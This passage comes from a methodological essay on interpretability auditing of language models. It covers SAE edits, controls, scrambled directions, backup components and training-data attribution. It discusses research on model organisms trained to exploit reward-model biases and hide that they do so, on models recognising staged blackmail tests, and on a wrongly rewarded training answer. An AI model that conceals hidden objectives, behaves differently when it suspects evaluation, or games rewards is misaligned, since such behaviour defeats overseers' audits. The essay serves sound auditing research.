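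They also tried to reduce the departure by adding a penalty to DAS that draws each patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the same intended values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the departure without lowering accuracy. In an artificial task, training with the penalty alone reduced the departure from 0.032 to 0.007 on their distance measure. They caution that a hidden route may still be active even when the departure is smaller, and they have no general method for telling harmful departures from harmless ones.

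### Reconstruction error in SAE edits

Editing a feature through an SAE adds a separate problem, because the SAE doesn't reproduce the activation exactly. For an activation x,

x = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + e,

where e is the reconstruction error, the part of x that the SAE misses. Suppose an auditor changes the first feature's strength from f₁ to f₁′ and gives the model the SAE's new output in place of x. The activation then changes by

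(f₁′ − f₁)d₁ − e.

The auditor meant to change one feature but has also deleted the SAE's reconstruction error. If the SAE explains 85% of the variance, the error is the other 15%, which may be larger than the intended edit.

Suppose ablating the "test" feature this way raises the blackmail rate from 2% to 9%. The auditor then passes the activation through the SAE without changing any feature, and the rate is 7%. Most of the increase therefore came from the SAE's reconstruction error.

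The remedy, which Lamsiyah and colleagues describe as an error-preserving edit, is to add e back:

x′ = x + (f₁′ − f₁)d₁.

If the auditor leaves the feature unchanged, the activation now stays exactly as it was. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that the edited activation can still be unlike any natural one. They suggest using replacement values that occur naturally, comparing the edit with others of the same size, and measuring changes in unrelated behaviour.

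Keeping the error term e can also hide a real effect. If the SAE captures only part of what the model represents about being tested, the rest may be in e, which the ablation doesn't change. An ablation that doesn't change the model's behavior is then weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information. A successful edit is also limited evidence, since SAEs with partly random components did about as well as trained ones on a test of causal editing.

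### Several explanations for one network

Even if an intervention stays within natural activations, its results may fit more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can do this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

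The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers ran every possible circuit on its own and found 85 that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. They then found an average of 535.8 consistent ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates. They also took two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network where patching had the effects each algorithm predicted. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

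As the hidden layers grew from two neurons wide to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four tasks, perhaps because it left less of the network unused. Language models do many tasks, so these counts may not carry over to them. But Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the competing explanations to disappear in large models has to show why. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one.

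The choice of mapping between network and algorithm also matters. DAS normally looks for an algorithm's variables in linear parts of the activation, such as a direction. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without this restriction, and under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be mapped perfectly onto any algorithm. In the paper's experiments, non-linear mappings reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the task with Mary and John in language models with random weights, which can't do the task.

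Restricting the search to linear mappings avoids this result, but the search would then miss any information the model stores nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. An accuracy of 95% therefore means little unless the auditor states what kind of mapping they used and how well it did on a random model.

SAEs raise a related question about which features exist at all. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs of different sizes trained on the same activations, including eight for GPT-2 Small with between 768 and 98,304 features. They added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one. Some features improved the reconstruction because they carried information that the smaller SAE had missed. Others made it worse because the smaller SAE already had that information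 and the added feature duplicated it. According to Lin and Liu, about a third of the larger SAE's features were absent from the smaller one.

Larger SAEs also merge features. A small SAE might have three features for colours and three for shapes, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger one can have nine features, one for each combination, and use only one at a time, which the sparsity penalty favours. Leask and colleagues trained further SAEs on the directions of existing features and found that many of these features split into recognisable parts. A feature for Einstein, for example, split into parts for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

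In the office case, one SAE might have a feature for staged blackmail scenarios, while a smaller one has separate features for fiction and for moral dilemmas. Ablating a feature from either SAE might change the model's behaviour, and auditors using different SAEs would then name different causes. Leask and colleagues advise trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. That is reasonable for someone building a tool, but an auditor who reports a cause should say whether the finding holds with a different SAE.

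### Backup components

Interventions can also miss a component that the model uses. Makelov and colleagues cite McGrath and colleagues (2023), who found that when an experimenter ablates one component of a language model, later components that are normally dormant can take over its function. The behaviour barely changes, so the experimenter wrongly concludes that the first component did nothing.

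Suppose component A contributes 1 to the output, and a later component B makes up whatever A fails to supply:

| Experiment | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ablate A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ablate B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ablate both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model may have a backup component, B, that produces the same output when component A is ablated. A produces the whole output in the unedited model, yet ablating it has no effect. Ablating each component in turn would suggest that neither matters.

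Components that share a function can be just as hard to find when tested one at a time. When Wu and colleagues searched individual attention heads in layer 8 of GPT-2 for the signal about name order, every head scored 0%. Two heads that earlier work had identified as important scored less than 20% together, and the researchers needed many heads to recover the signal fully. Testing only single heads would have led them to conclude that the signal was absent.

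Testing combinations helps, but the number of tests grows quickly. With 100 components there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. An option that takes fewer tests is to ablate A while holding the later components at the values they had in the unedited run. In the example, B then stays at 0 and the output falls to 0, which reveals A's role. However, an absent A and an inactive B never occur together in the unedited model, so this test can also put the model into an unnatural state. An auditor who wants to report that a feature plays no part in a behaviour should run the ablation both ways, with the later components free to change and with them held fixed.

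## Whether the effect belongs to the named variable

Suppose the auditor ablates the "test" feature, the blackmail rate rises from 2% to 10%, and the effect runs through the model's normal pathway rather than a dormant one. The auditor still has to ask whether an edit carrying no information about tests would have raised the rate as much.

A control can answer this. It is a second edit, made in the same place and by the same method, but without the claimed variable:

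specificity of the effect = effect of the target edit − effect of the control edit.

Suppose ablating the direction for the named variable raises the rate from 2% to 10%, an effect of 8 percentage points. Specificity here is that effect minus the effect of ablating a control direction. If ablating a random direction raises the rate from 2% to 3%, the specificity is 8 − 1 = 7 points. If ablating a direction fitted to scrambled labels raises it from 2% to 8%, the specificity is only 8 − 6 = 2 points, and the control reproduces 75% of the effect. The specificity measured on negative inputs is a different quantity and involves no edit.

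Many researchers compare their chosen direction only with random ones. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes its effects to the direction's specific orientation because random directions produced no clear, systematic change in a single run. But in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction shifted the measured outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at another. In *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (2026), several of the chosen directions did not clearly stand out from 20 random ones.

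### A cause known in advance

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, tested stricter controls in a setting where the cause of a model's answer was known. The models answered 2,116 multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Each question came with a cue, a sentence saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. In the three main models, the cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, from about 22% without it. The models' explanations attributed their answers to the cue in only 0.4%, 1.8% and 6.4% of cases.

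An explanation that omits the cue might still depend on it internally. To test this, Eftekharizadeh held the answer fixed at option X and compared runs in which the cue named X with runs in which it named a different wrong option, X′. An effect of 1 means that an edit shifts the model's probabilities for the first word of the explanation as far as changing the cue does.

The study examined three kinds of evidence that researchers commonly offer for use claims, each with its own control:

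| Evidence | What looks convincing | What else could produce it | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | A few components carry most of the effect | Those components matter for any text | Random components of the same kind and layer |
| Transport | Activations copied from the answering run change the explanation | Any foreign activation would change it | Activations from a run with a different cue |
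| Recoverable direction | A direction predicts the cue, and editing it changes the explanation | The fitting procedure yields such directions whatever the labels | A direction fitted to scrambled labels |

For attribution, the top 24 components carried 2.42 times as much of the effect as random sets. On a separate set of questions the ratio fell to 1.85, short of the required 2. The measure had worked in an earlier experiment with another kind of cue, where 24 of 476 components carried 91% of the effect on the answer, 2.85 times as much as random sets. But even there, the ratio dropped to 1.28 when the score covered the whole text instead of one position. The study's own standard also requires controls that match the components' general importance. The random sets matched the components only in kind and layer, so they were probably too weak a comparison.

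For transport, let Δ be the effect of copying activations from a run with the original cue, and Δ′ the effect of copying them from a run with the other cue. Then

generic part = (Δ + Δ′) / 2

cue-specific part = (Δ′ − Δ) / 2.

The first attempt gave Δ = 0.194 and Δ′ = 0.189, each about a fifth of the effect of changing the cue. The generic part is 0.1915 and the cue-specific part is −0.0025, so either Δ or Δ′ alone would have made a generic effect look like a substantial result. The copying had put activations for the cue's words onto other words in the question, and this misalignment alone moved the output. After Eftekharizadeh corrected it, neither part was distinguishable from zero, although the data did not rule out a cue-specific effect of about 2%.

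Both results come from one small model and the data Eftekharizadeh used to develop the methods, so they are better evidence of how a control can expose a mistake than of how models explain themselves.

### A direction that beat the random control

The third kind of evidence got a full test. For each question, Eftekharizadeh took the difference d between the activation when the cue named X′ and the activation when it named X. The next step was to fit one vector β for each option, so that d ≈ β(X′) − β(X). On questions left out of the fitting,

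R² = 1 − Σ‖d − (β(X′) − β(X))‖² / Σ‖d‖²

was between 0.94 and 0.97 in every model, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. The activations therefore contained the identity of the cue.

Eftekharizadeh then edited the activation along β(X′) − β(X), either erasing its component in that direction or replacing it with the component it has under the other cue. Each edit had two controls: a random direction that matched the typical geometry of the activations, and a direction from the same fitting procedure with the option labels scrambled. The target passed only if its effect was distinguishable from zero and the control reproduced less than half of it, even at the upper end of the 95% confidence interval.

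Here are the effects, as percentages of the effect of actually changing the cue:

| Model | R² | Erasing | Replacing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.94 | 0.00% | −0.02% | No measurable effect |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.97 | 0.00% | 0.01% | A measurable but tiny effect of replacing, which fails |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.95 | 0.28% | 0.00% | Scrambled labels reproduce 61–76% of the effect of erasing |
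| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.94 | −0.06% | 0.05% | Passes on replacing, but with unequal edits |

In Llama-3.2-3B, the true direction clearly beat the random one in all three repetitions, so an auditor with only that control would have reported a specific effect. However, the scrambled direction reproduced 61–76% of the effect with edits of about the same size. The true direction did measurably better than the scrambled one in two of the three repetitions, but not by enough to meet the standard.

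The effect was also very small, at 0.28% of the cue's influence. Even if it had passed, an effect of that size would not justify writing that this direction drives the explanation.

### Unequal edits

Eftekharizadeh later added the fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, under the same rules. It passed on replacement against both controls in all three repetitions, but an audit of the edit sizes makes this result much less convincing.

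Two directions of the same length can produce edits of very different sizes. If the activation is (6, 1), erasing the direction (1, 0) removes 6 and erasing (0, 1) removes 1. In Llama-3.2-1B, replacement along the true direction changed the activation about three times as much as replacement along the scrambled direction and about twelve times as much as replacement along the random one.

The scrambled direction produced 16–23% of the target's effect with edits 36–39% as large. If effects grow in proportion to the edit, equal edits would raise that share to about 40–65%, and the result would probably fail the 50% limit. The study did not correct for this difference in edit size, but reported it alongside the pass.

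Replacement produces unequal edits because the true direction is fitted to the change that the cue makes, so switching the cue moves the activation further along it than along other directions. An auditor who wants equal edits has to set their size directly. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) makes every edit a fixed fraction of the activation's length. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, adjust each edit until it disturbs the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. They measure the disturbance by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Matching edits by disturbance seems better suited to claims about specificity, because later layers can react strongly to an edit along one direction and hardly at all to an edit of the same length along another.

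Even with equal edits, it would be unclear which variable the direction encodes. The answer under discussion is always X, so changing the cue from X to X′ also changes whether the expert agrees with that answer. The effect in Llama-3.2-1B could therefore come from the change in agreement rather than the change in the named option.

### What scrambling leaves behind

A scrambled control direction can contain much of the real one. Luo and colleagues built steering directions by averaging the differences between paired examples, and built their controls by flipping the sign of each difference at random. Suppose ten pairs all have the same difference, u, and three of the signs flip. The sum is 7u − 3u = 4u, and after rescaling, the "scrambled" direction is u again.

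Real differences vary more than this, but the problem remains. Luo and colleagues made 320 scrambled directions for Qwen3-14B, using examples about whether a model gives in to a user's false belief. About a quarter of them had a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the true direction. Adding more pairs does not generally help, because the part of the vector that overlaps with the true direction shrinks at the same rate as the rest.

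Scrambled directions that overlapped more with the true direction had larger effects, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Four of the 320 scrambled directions had a larger effect than the true direction, and all four had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. That gives p = (1 + 4) / (320 + 1), or about 0.016, which is above the threshold of 0.01 that the researchers had set in advance. The true direction had a larger effect than all 320 random directions.

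The Llama-3.2-3B result probably has the same weakness. Scrambling the labels changes how the fitting procedure combines the differences, but not the differences themselves. An R² of 0.95 means that about 95% of their squared length consists of real differences between options. A scrambled direction is therefore mostly a mixture of those real differences and still carries information about the cue, though about the wrong pair of options. Some of the 61–76% may come from the variable that the control was supposed to lack.

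An auditor who uses scrambled labels as a control should report how closely the control directions align with the true one, as Luo and colleagues recommend. If they align closely, beating the control is strong evidence that the effect belongs to the named variable, but failing to beat it is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

Steering directions can pass this control. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters towards or away from seven behaviours, such as refusing requests or flattering the user. Raj fixed 109 combinations of layer and strength before the final test. On average, steering changed the probability of the intended answer by 12.4 percentage points.

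For each combination, Raj made 20 random and 20 scrambled directions and checked whether the real direction's effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile of each group. It did in 105 combinations for the random directions and in 79 for the scrambled ones. Some of the 26 combinations that make up the difference may be real effects that failed the stricter control. The scrambled directions had an average effect near zero, but that is weak evidence, since about half of them should point away from the behaviour and cancel out the rest.

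### Complete and selective edits

A control edit shows how much of an effect is generic, but not whether the target edit fully changed the claimed variable or also changed others. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) measures both.

They used BERT and sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door", with the verb hidden. The right verb form depends on whether "boy" is singular or plural, and "keys" should make no difference. The researchers edited the activations to change or remove the number of the subject. They then read both nouns' numbers from the result with validation probes, which they had trained on separate data. With distances between 0 and 1,

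completeness = 1 − distance between the subject's number as the probe reads it and as the edit intended it

selectivity = 1 − (change in the other noun's number / largest possible change)

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity).

This selectivity has nothing to do with the one that Hewitt and Liang defined for control tasks. The table gives three of the six methods, each at its most reliable setting in BERT's final layer:

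| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Switches the number, using linear probes | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Switches the number, using a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Removes the number | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |

Stronger edits were more complete, but past a certain strength they did more damage to the other noun's number. Low selectivity weakens a positive result, because the damage might have changed the output. If an auditor tries to remove a variable with a method like INLP and the behaviour stays the same, low completeness weakens that negative result, because the model may be using what the edit left in place.

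Canby and colleagues suspect that removal scores badly because every subject in an English sentence has a grammatical number, so the probes have to classify activations unlike any natural ones. Removal methods have also improved. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) found that these two alternatives removed information in a more targeted way.

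The edits in Eftekharizadeh's study were probably far from complete. Each edit changed one direction at one token and left the sentence about the expert in the prompt, where the model could read it again while generating its explanation. That could be why no edit had more than 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue.

A high reliability score can't establish a use claim by itself. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.87 on similar sentences with Llama-3-8B, against 0.77 for AlterRep. Its method computes the edit from the output, moving the activation in whichever direction most increases the model's preference for, say, "are" over "is". Such an edit is useful for controlling a model, but it makes "are" more likely by design, so its success isn't evidence that the model normally chooses the verb by representing the subject's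 number.

### Rules fixed before the results

Controls don't prevent false positives if an auditor keeps trying edits until one beats the controls. Suppose a model has 30 layers and testing each one has a 5% chance of a false positive. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. Eftekharizadeh therefore chose the layer with the highest R² on development data before looking at the effect of any edit there.

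This rule may select a layer other than the one where the model uses the information, because R² is highest where the activations reproduce the cue most literally. In these models, that was layer 2 or 3.

The study also divided its questions into 202 for developing the methods, 298 for settling the remaining choices and 1,616 for the final test. For each model, it drew a sample from the test questions and analysed it once. An auditor who had stopped at the second group would have reported an effect in Llama-3.2-1B that the final test did not reproduce. On the second group, erasing the direction had an effect of 0.18%, distinguishable from zero, while neither control had a measurable effect. On the test questions, the effect of erasing the direction was −0.06%, indistinguishable from zero.

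Fixing the strength of the edit in advance was just as important. Eftekharizadeh had named the text of the explanation as the main measure, but the edits left it unchanged in at least 96% of cases. The study reported this rather than raising the strength to make the text change, and based its conclusions on the probabilities for the first word instead.

Under these rules, a use claim requires a pass, but a pass isn't sufficient, because unequal edits or a second variable can also produce one. A failure means only that the claim is "not established" for that edit, at that place and strength. The study has a single author, covers four models with at most 8 billion parameters, and uses one type of cue in its final tests. Its results don't support the conclusion that explanations in general ignore the causes of answers.

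To conclude that an effect is absent, and not just unestablished, an auditor has to show that the test would have detected a real one. Luo and colleagues suggest trying directions whose overlap with the true one is known, and reporting how much overlap the test needs to detect them. Without such a check, if ablating the "test" feature does no more than the control, the auditor can write that the experiment did not establish that the feature made the model decline, but not that the model's suspicion of a test played no part.

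## Searching training data for shortcuts

The tests described so far vary the inputs or edit the activations. An auditor can also look for shortcuts in the data used to train the probe, SAE or verbalizer, and in the separate, far larger dataset used to train the audited model. The model's training data may contain a simpler explanation of its behaviour than the auditor's claim, or evidence that the claim is right.

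An auditor who wants to report that a model recognised a test has to consider both the probe's prompts and the model's training data. Even if the prompts are perfectly balanced, the model may remember reading about the test's blackmail scenario during training, without having any general concept of a test. Anthropic describes a similar case in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes brought up Jones Foods, a fictional company from published safety research, when asked about animal welfare. Anthropic believes this happened because the training data contained many transcripts released with that research.

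### The data behind the tool

For a probe, the auditor first lists everything that might differ between the two groups of prompts, such as length, topic, source, template and names. The auditor then trains a classifier on one suspected shortcut alone and compares it with the probe.

Suppose the tests tend to be longer than the ordinary prompts. A classifier that sees only the number of tokens gets 880 of 1,000 new prompts right, and the probe gets 930 right. The totals don't show whether the probe relies on length, so the auditor splits the prompts by whether length gives the right answer:

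| | Prompts | Probe correct |
|---|---|---|
| Length gives the right answer | 880 | 870 (99%) |
| Length gives the wrong answer | 120 | 60 (50%) |

A probe that ignored length should do about equally well in both rows, and one that used only length would get all 120 prompts in the bottom row wrong. This probe probably relies a good deal on length, although short tests might also be harder to recognise for some other reason.

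The auditor can then remove the shortcut by matching, which means pairing each test with an ordinary prompt of the same length and template. If there are too few matches, rebalancing is an alternative. Each prompt gets the weight

w = P(label) × P(shortcut) / P(label and shortcut together),

where each P is a share of the whole dataset, and "shortcut" means whichever value the prompt has, such as invented or real company names. Suppose 450 of 500 tests use invented names, and 450 of 500 ordinary prompts use real ones. The 900 typical prompts get a weight of 0.25 / 0.45, or about 0.56, and the 100 unusual ones get 0.25 / 0.05 = 5. Each of the four combinations then counts as 250 prompts, and a classifier that uses only the names drops from 90% accuracy to 50%.

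Weighting makes the estimate less precise. The 100 unusual prompts now carry half the weight, so by the usual formula, (Σw)² / Σw², the 1,000 prompts have an effective sample size of only 360. If every test had invented names and no ordinary prompt did, no weighting could separate the effect of being a test from the effect of invented names, and the auditor would have to write new prompts.

Matching and rebalancing deal only with shortcuts that the auditor has thought of. The auditor can look for others by training a classifier on word counts and checking which words it relies on most.

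A verbalizer needs a different search. Before reinforcement learning, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their verbalizer on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking at the end of each passage. They acknowledge that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. They used mainly ordinary text instead of chats to limit these biases, but did not study them carefully. An auditor could look for staged scenarios in this data and count how many of their summaries call them tests. If many do, the verbalizer may have learned to call such scenarios tests from Opus 4.5's guesses, and could do so whenever an activation comes from a similar one.

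### Replies in the wrong language

The best-documented search of a frontier model's training data is in Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, a distressed user wrote in English about drinking vodka while their mother slept in the next room, and the model replied in Russian.

The verbalizer, which the system card calls an activation oracle, mentioned Russian at the word "next", well before "vodka". At "sitting", it described a message in broken English, "likely translated from Russian". An SAE feature for Russia also became active at "next". When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They also examined five transcripts in which the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In these, the verbalizer named the eventual language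 long before the model used it, and hardly ever named other foreign languages.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples were faulty, pairing a prompt translated into English with a response still in the original language. They later found such examples.

The faulty data is good evidence about where the behaviour came from, because the error is specific and closely fits the symptom. It is weaker evidence for the verbalizer's claim that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. A model trained on such examples could learn to answer translated-sounding English in Russian without representing anything about the user, and the faulty data would be there either way. The behaviour alone might also have led someone to search for English prompts with Russian responses. But the verbalizer also mentioned translation, a detail that the behaviour doesn't obviously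 suggest and that the data confirmed.

An auditor who searches the training data for examples that fit a hypothesis may find them even if the hypothesis is false, because a large corpus contains examples of almost anything. A match is therefore stronger evidence when searches for false hypotheses rarely produce one. Suppose a search finds matching data for 95% of true hypotheses. If it also finds matches for 60% of false ones, a match raises the probability that a hypothesis is true from 50% to only 61%. If it finds matches for 5% of false ones, a match raises that probability to 95%. An auditor can estimate the rate of false matches by running the same search on decoys, which are equally specific hypotheses that nothing in the model suggested, and counting how many have a match.

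The published account of the case includes no decoys, no count of the faulty examples and no retraining without them. Retraining would be the most direct test of the cause, but other tests require less compute. If the faulty examples caused the switching, the model should switch most often to the languages that are most common in them, and prompts translated from a language that never occurs in them should not trigger a switch to that language.

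The same system card describes a geometry problem for which the model, during training, repeatedly worked out that the answer was 24 and then wrote 48, which the training process had wrongly rewarded. Anthropic traced the answer to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model read the question, and the verbalizer described a classic problem whose standard answer was 48. The data allow a sharper comparison here. Since every problem has a recorded label, an auditor could compare how often the model writes a different answer from the one it worked out on problems with wrong labels and on problems with right ones. Anthropic reports only that it often saw this behaviour where the label was wrong.

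### A planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) asked four teams to find out what was wrong with a model organism, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The model had been trained on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, the models that score answers during training. For example, reward models supposedly gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to answers that advised seeing a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

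The auditors' task was to find the common cause of the model's odd behaviors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that success in this earlier work relied crucially on access to the training data. The planted documents describe the biases openly, so a search for "reward model" will find them. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI agents later attempted the same task. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time, which rose to 42% when many agents pooled their findings. Interpretability tools and semantic search, which finds training documents by meaning rather than exact words, were key to success.

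According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Bricken and colleagues found that agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the planted documents but failed with one trained on a corpus without them. The SAE may therefore have been largely a complicated way to search for those documents. An auditor who reports that a feature revealed a hidden objective should check whether the SAE's own training data described that objective.

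In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' version of the game, the agents that succeeded without training data used a verbalizer trained on generic text. However, the verbalizer was a copy of the planted model, so it had inherited whatever that model had learned from the documents. Agents with an SAE trained on generic text found features for single habits, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but not for the habits' common cause.

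Agents that could search only the pretraining data, which contained the documents, did better than agents that could also search data from later stages of training. The second group seemed to assume that bad behaviour comes from the later stages, and mostly searched there.

An auditor can also search by feature, running training documents through the model and reading those on which a feature is strongest. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the planted model on Llama 3.3 70B and examined it with an SAE that had not been trained on the documents. They took the 20 features with the highest total strength at the marker that opens the model's reply. One was active where the model exploited a bias and where the planted documents mentioned the Oxford study. In the original Llama model, the same feature responded mainly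 to technical text, including chemistry. The researchers knew what the documents contained and are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't.

### Influence functions

Searching by text or feature finds training examples that resemble the behaviour. Influence functions instead estimate how the model would have differed without a given example. For a training example z and a query q, the score is

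influence = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

L is the loss, a measure of the model's error. The gradient ∇L(z) measures how the error on z changes with each weight, and the Hessian H describes how the average training error curves around the final weights. A positive score means that removing z should increase the error on q, so z helped the model with q.

A model with a single weight θ shows how the estimate works. Minimising the average of (θ − z)² / 2 over the examples 1, 2, 3 and 10 gives their average, θ = 4, with H = 1. The gradient for z = 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. Removing one of n examples should change θ by about H⁻¹∇L(z) / n, which here is −6 / 4 = −1.5, so the estimate of the new θ is 2.5. The true value is 2, the average of 1, 2 and 3. The estimate moves in the right direction but not far enough, because the formula calculates the effect of slightly reducing the example's contribution to the loss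 and extrapolates from that to removing it entirely.

The formula is harder to apply to language models because it assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the error, which rarely happens, and nobody can compute H⁻¹ exactly for billions of weights. Even exact scores could mislead. If 1,000 faulty examples teach the same habit, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each gets a low score although together they cause the behaviour. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, acknowledges this limit and checks its method by training 270 small models with different groups of data removed.

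Influence methods have a mixed record on language models. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) concludes that influence functions "consistently perform poorly in most settings". *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of factual questions. In one, an influence method did worse than BM25, a standard word-matching formula, at finding training documents that state the fact. In another, with models of 7 and 35 billion parameters, supporting documents were among the 500 highest-scoring ones in only 30–55% of cases.

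Sindlinger and colleagues also ran a more controlled test. They chose a property, such as the use of "himself" and "herself", and removed every training sentence they could find that had it. They trained one model on all the data and another on what was left. If only the first model preferred "The boy hurt himself" to "The boy hurt herself", they took the removed sentences as the source of that ability and checked whether influence functions gave them high scores. On average, the high-scoring examples were relevant, but they did not always have the property. An example can score highly because it shares something else with the query, so high scores can mislead a search for shortcuts.

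One remedy they use is to score each training example by a difference:

influence on "The boy hurt himself" − influence on "The boy hurt herself".

Whatever the two sentences share should mostly cancel out. In the office case, an auditor could take the influence on the staged scenario and subtract the influence on an ordinary-work version of it.

Researchers can also compute how training examples influence a model's internals. *Concept Influence* (2026) replaces the loss on the query with a concept, and *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) estimates how each of 200 fine-tuning examples changes the relation between SAE features and refusal in a small Llama model. This comes closer to explaining where the "test" feature came from, which is what an auditor wants to know.

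Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, confirmed influence scores by retraining. In models with 14 to 160 million parameters, they traced induction heads to training examples. These attention heads continue a pattern by copying what followed it earlier in the text. Many of the top-scoring examples were repetitive LaTeX or XML, two markup formats. Deleting the most influential examples, at most 10% of the data, delayed or suppressed the heads' development, and duplicating them sped it up. Deleting or duplicating the same number of random examples had no such effect. But all versions eventually reached similar induction scores, so the influential examples mostly affected when the heads formed. An auditor who had only the influence scores might have overstated the finding by reporting that markup files cause induction heads.

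Retraining remains the best check and the most expensive. Barez and colleagues describe datamodels, a method that trains many models on random subsets of the data and then fits

output ≈ c + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …,

where sᵢ is 1 if example i was in the subset and 0 if it wasn't, and wᵢ is the example's estimated influence. A cheaper method, TRAK, reaches comparable quality with only a few trained models. For a frontier model, even one full retraining is out of reach for an outside auditor, though a developer could repeat a short fine-tuning stage without the suspected examples.

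### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

These searches work best when the auditor already suspects a shortcut. Early successes suggested that explanations could also prompt that suspicion. Researchers used explanations to show that an image classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) published *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.

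Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested post hoc explanations on models trained with planted shortcuts. For a model that estimated age from hand X-rays, they put a hospital's tag on every training image from the youngest group. They also tried stripes and a blurred background as shortcuts. They counted a model as relying on a shortcut if adding it to other images changed the prediction to the class it was paired with in training more than 85% of the time, and as normal if that happened less than 10% of the time.

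When the testers knew about the tag and examined images that contained it, saliency maps did highlight it. Even then, the maps did poorly with the blur. They also produced false alarms. On a dog-photo task, the researchers compared maps based on plain gradients with an ideal map that marked only the tag. The similarity was 0.71 for models that relied on the tag and 0.76 for models that ignored it.

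The researchers then asked 200 people how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned one group about possible shortcuts. These are the median ratings for a model that relied on one:

| Explanation shown | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency maps | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

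The explanations made people somewhat more cautious, but only those who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the model. Concept scores measure how much a model depends on concepts that the user names, so they can't reveal a shortcut that nobody thought to name. Without a warning, people who saw influential training images gave the normal model a median of 3 as well, so the images did not help them tell the two models apart.

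*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts. Both studies compare models that have a shortcut with models that don't, but an auditor seldom has a version of the model without the shortcut for comparison.

Results on text are consistent with this. Adebayo and colleagues cite a similar experiment from 2021 in which success depended on the task and the kind of shortcut. In the game with the planted objective, agents with an SAE saw the chocolate feature but missed the cause. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) also found that SAEs gave an investigating agent little benefit on *AuditBench*, a benchmark of models with planted behaviours. An auditor who has read through a model's features and noticed no shortcut therefore has little reason to conclude that there isn't one.

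### Auditors without access to the data

Outside auditors often can't search the model's training data. Transluce's access at OpenAI, for example, covers a handful of models and their written reasoning. Published descriptions of training data aren't detailed enough to replace a search. A forum post, *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, complains that a Claude system card describes the training data only by category, such as public internet text and licensed data, with no breakdown by dataset.

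An auditor in this position can still do several things:

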